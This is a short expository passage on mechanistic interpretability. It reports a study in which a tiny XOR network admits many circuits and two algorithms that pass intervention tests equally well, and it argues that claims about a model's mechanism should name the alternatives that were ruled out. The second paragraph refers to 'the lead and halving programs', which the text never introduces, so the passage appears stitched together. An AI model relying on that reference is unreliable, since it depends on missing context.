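Even perfect results on intervention tests may not identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Two different algorithms also scored perfectly on the interchange tests, each at several locations in the network.

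Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that does so reliably may be good enough. To learn which steps the model takes, the auditor needs an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. Swapping the stored number is such an experiment for the lead and halving programs. Nobody can list every rival explanation for a large language model, so anyone making a claim about its mechanism should name the alternatives that the experiments ruled out.
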